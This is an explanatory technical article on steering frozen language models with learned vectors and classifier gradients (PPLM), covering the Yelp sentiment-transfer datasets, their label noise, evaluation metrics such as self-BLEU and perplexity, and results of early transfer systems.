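# Steering a frozen language model with learned vectors, and the Yelp sentiment benchmark

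## How a frozen language model can be steered

Activation steering is a family of methods for controlling what a language model writes by changing numbers inside the model while it runs. Someone who wants restaurant reviews with a positive tone could retrain the model on positive reviews or ask for that tone in the prompt. With activation steering, they instead add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the numbers the model computes as it generates each word. If the method works, the text becomes more positive, and removing the vector restores the original model. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) introduced the term "steering vector" and tried the method on sentences from Yelp reviews.

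The technique is a form of controllable text generation. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), distinguishes content control from attribute control. Content control makes the output follow exact rules, such as a length or a list of keywords, while attribute control shapes the text's sentiment, style, topic or safety. Steering vectors are mostly used for attribute control.

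### How a transformer writes

Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) divides the generation of one token into five stages. A tokenizer splits the text so far into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary ("cat" becomes 1777 in Braun's example). A lookup table turns each number into a vector, and the model adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which add information from the surrounding text. A prediction head converts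 the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Finally, a sampling rule picks one token, often the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

Steering happens in the model's layers. After each layer, the model has one vector per token, called the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 Meta model that Braun and many others have used for steering experiments, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

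A layer changes the activation by adding to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. The attention part gathers information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a matrix of output weights to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

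Each layer of GPT-2 adds its output to a running sum, so a researcher can steer the model by adding another vector to that sum. A vector added at layer 6 stays in the sum, and every later layer computes with it.

A model's weights are the numbers in the matrices it computes with. They are set during training and stay the same from one text to the next, while the model computes its activations afresh each time. Freezing a model means leaving every weight at its trained value. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can still run through a frozen model to calculate how an added vector should change to make a target text more likely, and then update only that vector. Subramani and colleagues adjusted at most 768 numbers in this way while keeping GPT-2's 117 million weights fixed.

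### Four places to apply control

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights from Θ to Θ + ΔΘ by continuing training on examples that have the wanted attribute. A variant called LoRA trains only two thin matrices in each layer and builds ΔΘ from them. According to *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025), LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning with far fewer trained parameters. An, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* that training-based methods give strong and stable control, but that they require labelled data and computation, and the result is tied to one model.

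One way to steer a frozen model is to change its input. A user can write an instruction in ordinary words, which requires no training, but the model may not follow it. A researcher can also train a soft prompt, which is a set of vectors placed before the input. The frozen model processes these vectors as if they were words. Prefix-tuning, an early method of this kind, trains only about 0.1% as many numbers as the model has weights.

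Steering vectors act on the model's activations. Braun notes that they usually need less data than fine-tuning, take little compute to apply and can be combined with prompts. However, someone has to choose which layer to steer, and An and colleagues warn that disturbing the model's internal computation can damage fluency or reasoning. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users don't have if they can only send text to a company's server.

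Some methods change the output probabilities after the layers have finished. DExperts, a method from 2021, fine-tunes one model on text with the wanted attribute and another on text with the opposite attribute, then adds the difference between their logits to the main model's logits. An and colleagues use no extra models. They count which tokens are typical of, say, elementary-level prose and add a constant to the logits of those tokens whenever they are already among the likely candidates. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote texts at one of three reading levels, this raised accuracy from 37% with a prompt alone to 85%. However, they used base models without instruction tuning, so prompting alone was unlikely to work well.

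These categories overlap, and published classifications place some methods differently. An and colleagues class PPLM, a 2019 method that uses a classifier to adjust activations during generation, as activation-based steering, while Liang and colleagues' survey classes it as decoding-time intervention. They also differ on prefix-tuning, which An and colleagues count as training and Liang and colleagues count as prompting. Sorted by where the change is made, PPLM belongs with the activation methods and prefix-tuning with the input methods. Researchers also call control plug-and-play when the added part can be attached to a frozen model and removed again, a label that covers soft prompts, steering vectors and changes to the logits.

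### The steering equation

The basic rule is

h′ = h + λv

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and λ is the steering strength. A larger λ pushes harder, and a negative λ pushes the other way. The user also has to decide at which tokens to add the vector. Subramani and colleagues found that a single addition at the first step of writing could be enough, whereas Braun adds the vector at every step. The methods differ most in where v comes from: some learn it by gradient descent, others average activations that they have recorded from example texts.

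A toy model shows the arithmetic. Its activations have two numbers and its vocabulary has two words, "good" and "bad". The text so far is "The soup was", and the last activation is h = (−0.5, 2). The output weights are (1, 0.5) for "good" and (−1, 0.5) for "bad", which gives these logits:

good: 1 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5

bad: (−1) × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

Softmax gives "good" a probability of e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1.5) = 1.65 / 6.13, or 27%. We now add the steering vector v = (1, 0) at two strengths.

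| λ | h′ | Logit of "good" | Logit of "bad" | P("good") | P("bad") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | (0.5, 2) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 95% | 5% |

Each unit of λ raises the logit of "good" by two points relative to "bad", but the probability of "good" levels off as it nears 100%. Under greedy decoding, this gradual change isn't visible in the output, because the toy model writes "bad" whenever λ is below 0.5 and "good" whenever it is above.

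The toy example is misleading in that it adds v at the very end, where the effect on each word's logit is λ times a fixed number, whatever the text says. This controls the output probabilities directly, by giving each word a constant bonus or penalty. When v is added in a middle layer, the later layers process it together with the context, so its effect can differ from one sentence to the next. Subramani and colleagues measured how much the location matters by training vectors to make GPT-2 reproduce given sentences. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 scored above 99 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100, while vectors added just before the prediction head scored 6.7. The researchers suspect that too little of the model remains after that point to make use of the vector. This is consistent with the algebra, since giving the same words the same bonus at every step can hardly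 produce a sentence in order. The drawback of the middle layers is that no sum as simple as the one in the table predicts what a given λ will do.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, traces techniques like steering to the idea that the model already contains the information needed for the target output. Steering vectors also rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode features, such as sentiment, as directions in activation space. How far an activation extends along a direction then gives the strength of the feature, as the first coordinate does in the toy example. Braun considers the strong version of the hypothesis, that all or nearly all features work like this, almost certainly false. The weak version, that some do, has better support because researchers have found directions that predict sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and have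 changed the output by moving activations along them. Directions for different features can also overlap. Braun cites a 2023 finding that steering toward positive sentiment made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Two tasks under one name

Sentiment became the usual test attribute largely for practical reasons. Star ratings provide huge numbers of labels, sentiment classifiers are easy to train or download, and anyone can see whether "bland" has changed to "tasty". *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) reviews 110 papers that proposed control methods, in which sentiment, topic and required keywords were the most common targets.

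"Controlling sentiment" can refer to two different tasks. One is sentiment transfer, in which the system must flip a sentence's sentiment while keeping its content, so a complaint about the desserts should not become praise for the soup. In one of Subramani and colleagues' examples, "the desserts were very bland" stayed unchanged at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5.

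In sentiment-controlled continuation, the model continues an opening in a requested sentiment, with no source sentence to preserve. Given "The pasta we ordered" and asked for positive text, it might write "arrived hot and tasted wonderful", or it might praise the waiter. *Palette of Language Models* (2025) uses a harder version, in which the model receives the first 32 tokens of a film review and has to continue in the opposite sentiment. Even then, the opening stays unchanged, and the new text only has to follow from it.

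A model's success at continuing text in a style is weak evidence that it can rewrite text in that style. *Adapting Language Models for Non-Parallel Author-Stylized Rewriting* (2019) reports that GPT-2, after fine-tuning on a style, produced text related to the prompt but did poorly at keeping the prompt's information, which rewriting requires.

### The usual scores

*A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) lists three criteria for a rewritten sentence: it should have the target style, keep the original content and be fluent. Each criterion has a standard automatic score. When a model continues a prompt instead of rewriting a sentence, there is no original content to keep, so only the style and fluency scores apply.

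**Control accuracy** is the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the requested class:

control accuracy = (outputs classified as requested) / (all outputs)

Lorandi and Belz average their measure, control effectiveness, over three classifiers because a single classifier can give a misleading result. Their three sentiment classifiers labelled between 86% and 95% of Yelp reviews correctly.

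**BLEU** comes from machine translation and measures how many runs of words an output shares with a reference text. In its common form, BLEU-4, the formula is

BLEU = B × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the output that also occur in the reference, and B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

In work on sentiment transfer, **self-BLEU** is the BLEU score of a rewritten sentence against its source, used as a proxy for how much content the rewrite preserves. For the dessert sentence, counting the full stop as a word, the four shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and the score is 54. A system that copied its input would score 100 without changing the sentiment, so self-BLEU is useful only alongside control accuracy.

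The name "Self-BLEU" can be confusing because it also refers to a different quantity. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) defines Self-BLEU as the average similarity between each text a model generates and the rest of its output. A high value there is bad because it indicates that the model keeps producing much the same text. *Text Style Transfer* (2024) avoids the confusion by calling the comparison with the source "source-BLEU".

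**Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to a language model, often GPT-2, and serves as a stand-in for fluency. For a text of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that a language model assigned the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1 in 20. More fluent text usually has lower perplexity, but dull and repetitive text can have low perplexity too.

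## The Yelp review data and the sentiment-transfer task

Papers on controlling sentiment often report results "on Yelp", a name that covers two datasets. Both come from reviews on Yelp, a website where customers rate restaurants and other businesses from one to five stars. One dataset contains whole reviews and is used to train and test classifiers. The other contains short single sentences for rewriting. Subramani and colleagues tried their steering vectors on sentences like these.

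### Whole reviews and single sentences

Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built the Yelp polarity set for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), to test neural networks that read text character by character. They took 280,000 training reviews and 19,000 test reviews for each class from the 1,569,264 reviews in the 2015 Yelp Dataset Challenge. They say they counted one and two stars as negative, and three and four stars as positive. This rule omits five-star reviews, which may be a slip in the wording.

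Shen, Lei and colleagues made the Yelp sentence set for *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (2017). They labelled restaurant reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer than three as negative. They dropped reviews longer than 10 sentences, split the rest into sentences and dropped any sentence longer than 15 words, which left about 350,000 positive and 250,000 negative sentences. They also replaced every word that occurred fewer than five times with a placeholder token, which left a vocabulary of about 10,000 words. *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Autoencoders for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2020) describes a split of 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test sentences, which fits the exact counts in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (2018).

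Many later papers use the version from *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018). Its training set is almost the same size, with 266,041 positive and 177,218 negative sentences according to *Style Transformer* (2019), but its test set has only 500 sentences per class. *StyleFlow* (2022) reports an average sentence length of 8.9 words.

| | Polarity set (2015) | Sentence set (2017) | Sentence set (2018 version) |
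|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whole review | Sentence of up to 15 words | Sentence of up to 15 words |
| Training | 560,000 | 444,101 | 443,259 |
| Validation | None listed | 63,483 | 4,000 |
| Test | 38,000 | 126,670 | 1,000 |
| Human rewrites | None | None | One per test sentence |

The sentence labels are less reliable than the review labels because customers rate a whole visit, and Shen and colleagues gave every sentence the label of its review. If a one-star review contains "we ordered two pizzas", that sentence counts as negative. The researchers called the assumption "clearly an oversimplification" and dropped long reviews because these contain more background sentences. People who later judged 500 of the test sentences still found 37 of them neutral.

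*IMaT* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) measured the noise by showing two native English speakers 100 of the sentences without labels. On average the annotators couldn't decide on 11% of the sentences, and they disagreed with each other on 16%. Where they did decide, their answers matched the dataset's labels with an F1 score of 93.2 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of correct labels among those given with the share of true cases found). This is clean data by the standards of the field. In a similar dataset for rewriting text by the author's gender, the annotators couldn't decide on 88% of sentences. The noise still matters for rewriting, because a system can't flip the sentiment of a neutral sentence. *DynaSent* (2020), a later collection of Yelp sentences, avoided inherited labels by having people judge each sentence separately, with "no sentiment" and "mixed sentiment" among the options.

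### Learning without pairs

Translation systems usually learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. Sentiment transfer has no natural supply of matching pairs, since a customer who complains about the soup doesn't also write a positive version of the same sentence. The Yelp dataset contains a set of positive sentences and a set of negative ones, with no pairing between them.

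Suppose half the negative sentences are "the soup was bad" and half are "the waiter was bad", and the positive set has the same two sentences with "good" in place of "bad". One rule for making the negative sentences positive keeps the topic and changes the adjective. Another turns complaints about the soup into praise for the waiter, and complaints about the waiter into praise for the soup. Both rules produce exactly the right positive set, so a system can't determine from the two sets alone which rule to learn. If 70% of the sentences in each set were about soup, however, the second rule would produce 70% praise for the waiter, while the real positive set would have only 30%.

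Shen and colleagues put the problem in terms of probability. They assume that a sentence x comes from a style y and a hidden content z. A negative sentence x₁ and its positive counterpart x₂ share the same content, so their joint probability is

p(x₁, x₂ | y₁, y₂) = ∫ p(z) · p(x₁ | y₁, z) · p(x₂ | y₂, z) dz

The data show how common each x₁ and each x₂ is, but not which x₁ belongs with which x₂. Whether a system can recover the pairing depends on how varied the content is. If the content vectors form a round cloud (a standard Gaussian distribution) and the style rotates it, the cloud looks the same afterwards, so the rotation can't be recovered from any amount of data. The paper proves that if the cloud is a mixture of Gaussians, at least two of them with different shapes, the data determine the transformation, provided the style only stretches, rotates or shifts the cloud. The researchers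 concluded that the content vector should hold most of a sentence's complexity and the style should have a fairly simple effect.

### The cross-aligned autoencoder

Their system is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that turns an input into a vector and then rebuilds the input from that vector. Both networks are recurrent, meaning they process one word at a time and update a running vector after each.

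1. The encoder starts from the sentence's sentiment label and reads the sentence. Its final running vector is the content vector z.
2. The generator starts from z and a sentiment label, and writes a sentence. It acts as two decoders, one for each sentiment, although both use the same network.
3. With the original label, the generator has to rebuild the input. The reconstruction loss, L_rec, is the negative log probability that it gives to the original words.
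4. With the opposite label, the generator writes the transferred sentence. No correct answer exists to compare this with, so the researchers train two more networks, called discriminators. One learns to separate real positive sentences from negative sentences that the system has made positive, and the other does the same in the opposite direction.
5. The encoder and generator learn to minimise L_rec − (L_adv,1 + L_adv,2), where the last two terms are the discriminators' losses. They therefore improve by rebuilding sentences well and by making the discriminators fail.

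Step 5 needs a workaround because gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of a word. During transfer, the generator instead receives its own probabilities over the vocabulary as its next input, sharpened so that nearly all the weight falls on one word. The discriminators compare sequences of the generator's running vectors rather than the words themselves. The method is called "cross-aligned" because they compare real sentences of one sentiment with sentences transferred from the other.

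A simpler version uses one discriminator, which compares only the content vectors of positive and negative sentences. This version's control accuracy was 48.3%, compared with 78.4% for the full system. A variational autoencoder, which pushes the content vectors toward the round cloud in the earlier example, reached 23.2%. A 2017 system by Hu and colleagues, which uses a sentiment classifier to guide training directly, had the best control accuracy, at 83.5%.

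In the human evaluation, Hu and colleagues' system also did better on sentiment (70.8% correct against 62.6%) and on fluency (3.2 against 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 4). Judges then saw each source sentence with both outputs and chose which, if either, kept the meaning but reversed the sentiment. Shen and colleagues' system succeeded on 41.5% of sentences and Hu and colleagues' on 41.0%. The test used fewer than 500 sentences, so the difference is only two or three sentences, effectively a tie.

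The sample outputs show how both systems fail. Given "i love the ladies here!", the cross-aligned autoencoder produced "i hate the doctor here!", which correctly makes the sentiment negative but also changes the ladies to a doctor. Hu and colleagues' system produced "i avoid all the time!" from the same input. The first error is an example of the soup-and-waiter problem. The discriminators check whether transferred sentences look like real negative sentences as a group, and complaints about doctors do. Another input, "came here with my wife and her grandmother!", is labeled positive but expresses no clear opinion. The cross-aligned autoencoder replaced the grandmother with a son, and Hu and colleagues' system produced "came here with my wife and hated her!"

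Later evaluations were much less favourable. Li and colleagues asked workers to rate grammar, content and sentiment from 1 to 5, and counted an output as successful only if it scored 4 or 5 on all three. The cross-aligned autoencoder succeeded 14% of the time. Jin and colleagues reimplemented it, applied the same criterion and got 5.5%. Its control accuracy was nearly the same in the two papers, at 73.7% and 73.4%. The human figures aren't directly comparable, because the question changed after 2017 and because, as Li and colleagues warn, raters judge a sentence largely against the others they see with it. Even so, an overall success rate of 41.5% shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the system.

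Researchers also came to doubt that the content vector was free of sentiment at all. Li and colleagues found that an encoder can often fool a discriminator without removing the sentiment. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Revision in Continuous Space*, stopped trying to remove it. They encode a sentence as a vector z and use trained predictors to measure its sentiment and the words it is likely to produce. They then revise the vector:

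ẑ = z − η · (gradient of the sentiment loss + c · gradient of the content loss)

Here η is the step size and c sets how strongly the revision protects the content. The system repeats the step, up to a maximum number of rounds, until the sentiment predictor is confident enough, and then decodes the result. Changing a hidden vector while the decoder's weights stay fixed is already close to activation steering, but the researchers had to train the whole autoencoder for this purpose, whereas a steering vector is added to a general language model.

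### Delete, retrieve, generate

Li and colleagues took a simpler approach. They reasoned that the sentiment of a review sentence usually depends on a few words, so a system can delete those words and fill the gaps. In "The chicken was delicious", for example, it only has to replace "delicious".

To find such words, the system counts how often each phrase of up to four words occurs in the two piles. For a phrase u in a negative sentence, the score is

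s(u) = (count of u in negative sentences + 1) / (count of u in positive sentences + 1)

On Yelp, a phrase counts as a sentiment marker if it scores above 15. If "very rude" occurred 299 times in negative sentences and 9 times in positive ones, its score would be (299 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 30, and the system would delete it. If "service" were equally common in both, it would score 1, and the system would keep it.

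Next, the system searches the opposite pile for a sentence whose remaining words resemble those of the source, with more weight on rare words. The remaining words matter because they limit what can fill the gap: "bland" fits after "The chicken was", while "rude" doesn't. Finally, the system writes the output, for which the researchers tested four methods:

- *Retrieve only* returns the sentence it found, unchanged.
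- *Template* puts the markers of the retrieved sentence into the gaps.
- *Delete only* gives a recurrent network the remaining words and the requested sentiment, and ignores the retrieved sentence.
- *Delete and retrieve* gives the network the remaining words and the markers of the retrieved sentence.

The two networks learn by reconstructing training sentences from the words left after the markers are removed, so they don't need paired sentences. For the last method, the researchers randomly replace about one marker in ten with a similar one, such as "was very rude" with "very rude". Without this noise, the network would only learn to recombine the marker with the remaining words.

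| System | Judged successful | Control accuracy | BLEU against human rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 14% | 73.7% | 3.1 |
| Retrieve only | 25% | 95.4% | 0.4 |
| Template | 21% | 81.7% | 11.8 |
| Delete only | 24% | 85.7% | 7.5 |
| Delete and retrieve | 29% | 88.7% | 8.4 |
| Human rewrite | 75% | – | – |

In the second row, a program that only retrieves existing review sentences succeeded almost twice as often as the cross-aligned autoencoder, a neural system of the time. The retrieved sentences are perfectly fluent and have the correct sentiment, and occasionally they are on the right subject.

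Users can also adjust the deletion threshold without retraining the model. Lowering it removes more words, which changes the sentiment more reliably but preserves less of the content. Later steering methods allowed a similar adjustment through steering strength.

Deleting words has its own failures. Jin and colleagues' reimplementation turned "Thank you ladies for being awesome!" into "Thank you ladies for being didn't." *Exploring Contextual Word-level Style Relevance for Unsupervised Style Transfer* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that the deleted words often carry content too. "Delicious" indicates both that the sentence is about taste and that the customer was pleased. The method also has nothing useful to delete when the sentiment is only implied. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives an example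 of a complaint with no negative words, "The only thing I was offered was a free dessert!!!"

### The human-written references

Li and colleagues also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to do the task by hand for all 1,000 test sentences. With these references, outputs could be compared with human rewrites as well as with their source sentences. The team also used them to check its assumption about sentiment words. On Yelp, people changed 72% of the words that the system had marked as sentiment and kept 61% of the words it had marked as content. In a sample of 50 sentences where people departed from the expected pattern, 70% of the changed content words were unimportant, such as "whole" in "whole experience". When people kept a sentiment word, it was usually because they had changed the words around it, as in turning "don't like" into "like".

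One reference per sentence is too few, because good rewrites can be worded very differently. Jin and colleagues cite "i will definitely not return often!" and "I won't be returning any time soon.", which are equally acceptable but have a BLEU score of 0 against each other. Luo and colleagues therefore commissioned three more rewrites of each test sentence, creating the test set with four references. Jin and colleagues separately added four rewrites per sentence to the original reference, for a total of five, although the 800 new rewrites they report would cover only 200 sentences at four each.

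BLEU scores depend heavily on the number of references. The delete-and-retrieve system scored 8.4 against one reference in its original paper and 31.1 against four in Luo and colleagues' evaluation. The cross-aligned autoencoder's score rose from 3.1 to 17.9. A BLEU score for Yelp is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which references it used.

### What the data reward

Sentiment on Yelp is easy to tell from individual words and short phrases. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on whole reviews, a simple linear classifier that counted phrases of up to five words had the lowest error on the polarity set, 4.36%, outperforming every neural network they tried. The sentence set has the same vocabulary of praise and complaint, in sentences of about nine words. In *Style Transfer as Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2018) could start from a table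 of word swaps, such as "hate" to "love", built from word frequencies and similarities. They used the table to produce rough sentence pairs, then trained translation models on those pairs.

Swapping words scores well on automatic metrics. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the template method had a control accuracy of 81.8% and a BLEU score of 45.5 against four references. Of the eleven automatic systems they tested, only their own had a higher BLEU score. But human raters in the 2018 study gave the template method's grammar only 3.0 out of 5.

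Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, included a system that copies its input unchanged. It had the lowest perplexity in their comparison, and its BLEU score against the human references was 22.5, higher than that of any real system. It scored badly only on control accuracy, at 4.1%. The best strategy for the three scores together is therefore to change the input only enough for the classifier to assign the target sentiment.

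One of their own models learned such a strategy during training, putting a strongly emotional word in front of the sentence and leaving the rest almost untouched. Its control accuracy was 95.2%, but fell to 58.4% when the researchers removed the first word of each output. A related model, trained to maximise overlap with the source, added "great" to the front of a sentence about a first stop in looking for a wedding dress. The output had a self-BLEU of 91.2, while changing "first" to "best" gave a natural sentence with a self-BLEU of only 64.8. The source sentence is also another example of the labelling problem, since it is neither positive nor negative.

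Liu and colleagues reduced the trick by adding a discriminator that penalised unnatural sentences. With it, removing the first word lowered their final model's score by only six points, from 94.2% to 88.2%. Human rewrites in the same comparison had a self-BLEU of 22.5, against 52.6 for the final model, so people changed far more of each sentence than the system did.

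## Steering with a classifier's gradient

Researchers trained the sentiment-transfer systems of 2017 and 2018 for that one task. By 2019 they could start from GPT-2, which already wrote fluent English, and try to control its sentiment without retraining it. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto et al., 2019) attached a small classifier to GPT-2 and used the classifier's gradient to change GPT-2's activations before each new token. The method, PPLM, gave plug-and-play control its name. PPLM continues a prompt rather than rewriting a sentence, so its scores can't be compared with the Yelp scores in the previous section.

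### A language model times a classifier

The goal is to sample a text x that has an attribute a, such as positive sentiment. Bayes' rule splits the probability of such a text into two parts:

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The language model provides p(x), the probability of the text, and a classifier provides p(a|x), the probability that the text has the attribute. Because the two parts are separate, a new attribute requires only a new classifier. Dathathri and colleagues took the approach from a 2017 system for generating images.

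The toy model in the first section gave "good" a probability of 27% after "The soup was", and "bad" 73%. Suppose a classifier gives "The soup was good" a 90% chance of being positive and "The soup was bad" a 10% chance. Multiplying each word's probability by its sentence's chance of being positive gives 0.27 × 0.9 = 0.243 for "good" and 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.073 for "bad". Dividing each product by their sum gives new probabilities of 77% for "good" and 23% for "bad".

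Scoring two sentences this way is easy, but there are too many possible paragraphs to score them all, so PPLM approximates the formula one token at a time. It shifts the model's activations in the direction that raises log p(a|x) and uses the original model's probabilities to keep p(x) from falling too far.

### One token, step by step

PPLM changes the keys and values, which are activations that a transformer stores as it reads, one key and one value per token in every layer. When the model processes a new token, attention compares it with the stored keys to set a weight for each earlier token, then adds up the values using those weights. The researchers chose to change the keys and values because earlier text affects later predictions only through them. PPLM has to find a change ΔH to the full set of stored keys and values, H, and ΔH starts at zero.

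1. In a forward pass, GPT-2 processes the latest token together with H and gives a probability to every possible next token.
2. PPLM calculates the attribute score, log p(a|x). With a word list, this is the log of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words. With a classifier, PPLM averages GPT-2's final activations over the text and passes the average through a single layer with about 1,000 weights per attribute.
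3. A backward pass calculates the gradient g of the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the keys and values raises the score fastest. GPT-2's weights stay fixed.
4. PPLM takes a step in that direction, ΔH ← ΔH + η · g / ‖g‖. Here η is the step size, and dividing by the gradient's length ‖g‖ makes every step equally long. Steps 1 to 4 run between 3 and 10 times.
5. In a final forward pass, GPT-2 uses H + ΔH in place of H and produces new probabilities.
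6. PPLM samples the next token from the ten most likely ones, and the procedure starts again.

The classifier in step 2 has to score a text whose next token hasn't been chosen yet, so PPLM feeds GPT-2 a blend of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, much as Shen and colleagues did to train their autoencoder. Each update uses only one token beyond the existing text.

The updates change the model's stored record of the earlier words but leave the words themselves unchanged. Dathathri and colleagues describe the updates as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". Their results with word lists fit this description. When they steered GPT-2 with a list of science words, it also became more likely to write related words that weren't on the list. One sample contained "question" and "philosophers" before the first listed word, "laws".

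### Keeping the text fluent

If PPLM used only the classifier's gradient, it would soon produce badly written text that the classifier scores highly, like the output of the Yelp system that put "great" in front of a sentence. PPLM has two safeguards against this.

The first is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the changed probabilities p̃ have moved from the original ones p:

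KL = Σ p̃(w) · log( p̃(w) / p(w) )

The sum runs over all possible next tokens w. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and 0.88 when steering moves "good" from 27% to 90% in the soup example. PPLM multiplies the penalty by 0.01 and subtracts the result from the attribute score before calculating the gradient.

The other safeguard, called fusion, applies after the update. PPLM samples from a weighted geometric mean of the new and the original probabilities:

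p_final(w) ∝ p̃(w)^γ · p(w)^(1−γ)

The researchers found that values of γ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well, and used 0.95 for sentiment. Fusion reduces the 90% for "good" to 88% at γ = 0.95 and to 83% at γ = 0.8. The effect is much larger for a token to which the original model assigns almost no probability.

These safeguards fail if the step size is too large. With the prompt "The potato" and the science list, GPT-2 wrote readable text at step sizes up to 0.04. At 0.05 it wrote one sentence and then repeated "experiment". The researchers could prevent much of this by stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens.

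PPLM can also use the attribute score more simply, to rank finished texts. It generates ten, discards the repetitive ones and keeps the one with the highest score. This ranking mattered as much as the gradient.

### The sentiment experiment

The base model was the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Dathathri and colleagues trained the sentiment classifier on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, then tested the steering on 15 openings that mostly had nothing to do with films, such as "The chicken", "The lake" and "The year is 1910." They generated 45 texts for each sentiment. Nine annotators compared the texts in pairs, three to a pair, and could answer that both or neither had the requested sentiment. They also rated fluency from 1 to 5. The researchers also scored sentiment automatically, using a different classifier trained on IMDb film reviews.

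| Version | Correct sentiment (people) | Correct sentiment (classifier) | Perplexity | Fluency (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| Unmodified, best of ten | 41.5% | 62.2% | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| Gradient updates | 39.6% | 64.4% | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| Gradient updates, best of ten | 73.7% | 78.8% | 46.6 | 3.29 |

In the annotators' ratings, the gradient alone controlled sentiment no better than picking the best of ten ordinary samples, and its text was clearly less fluent. It raised the share of negative texts only from 34.8% to 37.8%, but raised the share of positive texts, which GPT-2 rarely wrote without steering, from 3.7% to 41.5%. Only combining the gradient with ranking gave strong control in both directions. For topic control, the gradient raised the share of on-topic texts from 11.1% to 46.9%. Ranking alone reached only 15.8%, since it can't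 help much if none of the ten samples is on topic.

The automatic scores did not fully match the human ratings. Perplexity was almost the same with and without gradient updates, although the annotators' fluency rating fell by three quarters of a point. The classifier scored unmodified GPT-2 at 52.2%, probably because it had to label every text positive or negative, while people could answer "neither".

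The annotators then compared the full method with three other systems:

- CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights whose training text carried labels such as review ratings, scored 76.7% against PPLM's 70.0%.
- Weighted decoding, which uses PPLM's classifier to reweight the output probabilities directly, scored 18.9% against 61.1%.
- A GPT-2 model fine-tuned for positivity with human feedback scored 13.3% against 84.4%, on positive text only.

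PPLM came close to a much larger model built for control, which was a strong result in 2019. But its score for positive text was 74.8% when annotators compared PPLM's own versions and 84.4% when they compared it with the fine-tuned model, so their judgements depended partly on the other text in the pair.

The samples also show how much freedom the task allows. Given "The chicken", GPT-2 wrote "The chicken was delicious" when steered toward positive sentiment. When steered toward negative, it extended "chicken" to "chickenpox" and wrote about an epidemic. Given "The food is awful" and steered toward positive, it praised a rock musical. This counts as a successful continuation but would fail as sentiment transfer, because the complaint about the food is still there.

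### The cost, and the difference from a steering vector

Each update needs a forward and a backward pass through the language model, so ten updates per token are slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) measured 3.116 seconds per token for PPLM on GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.060 seconds for the model alone. At that rate, a 100-token review takes over five minutes instead of six seconds. On the smaller GPT-2 Large, *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured 25.39 seconds for a continuation of up to 20 tokens, about 270 times as long as the unmodified model took.

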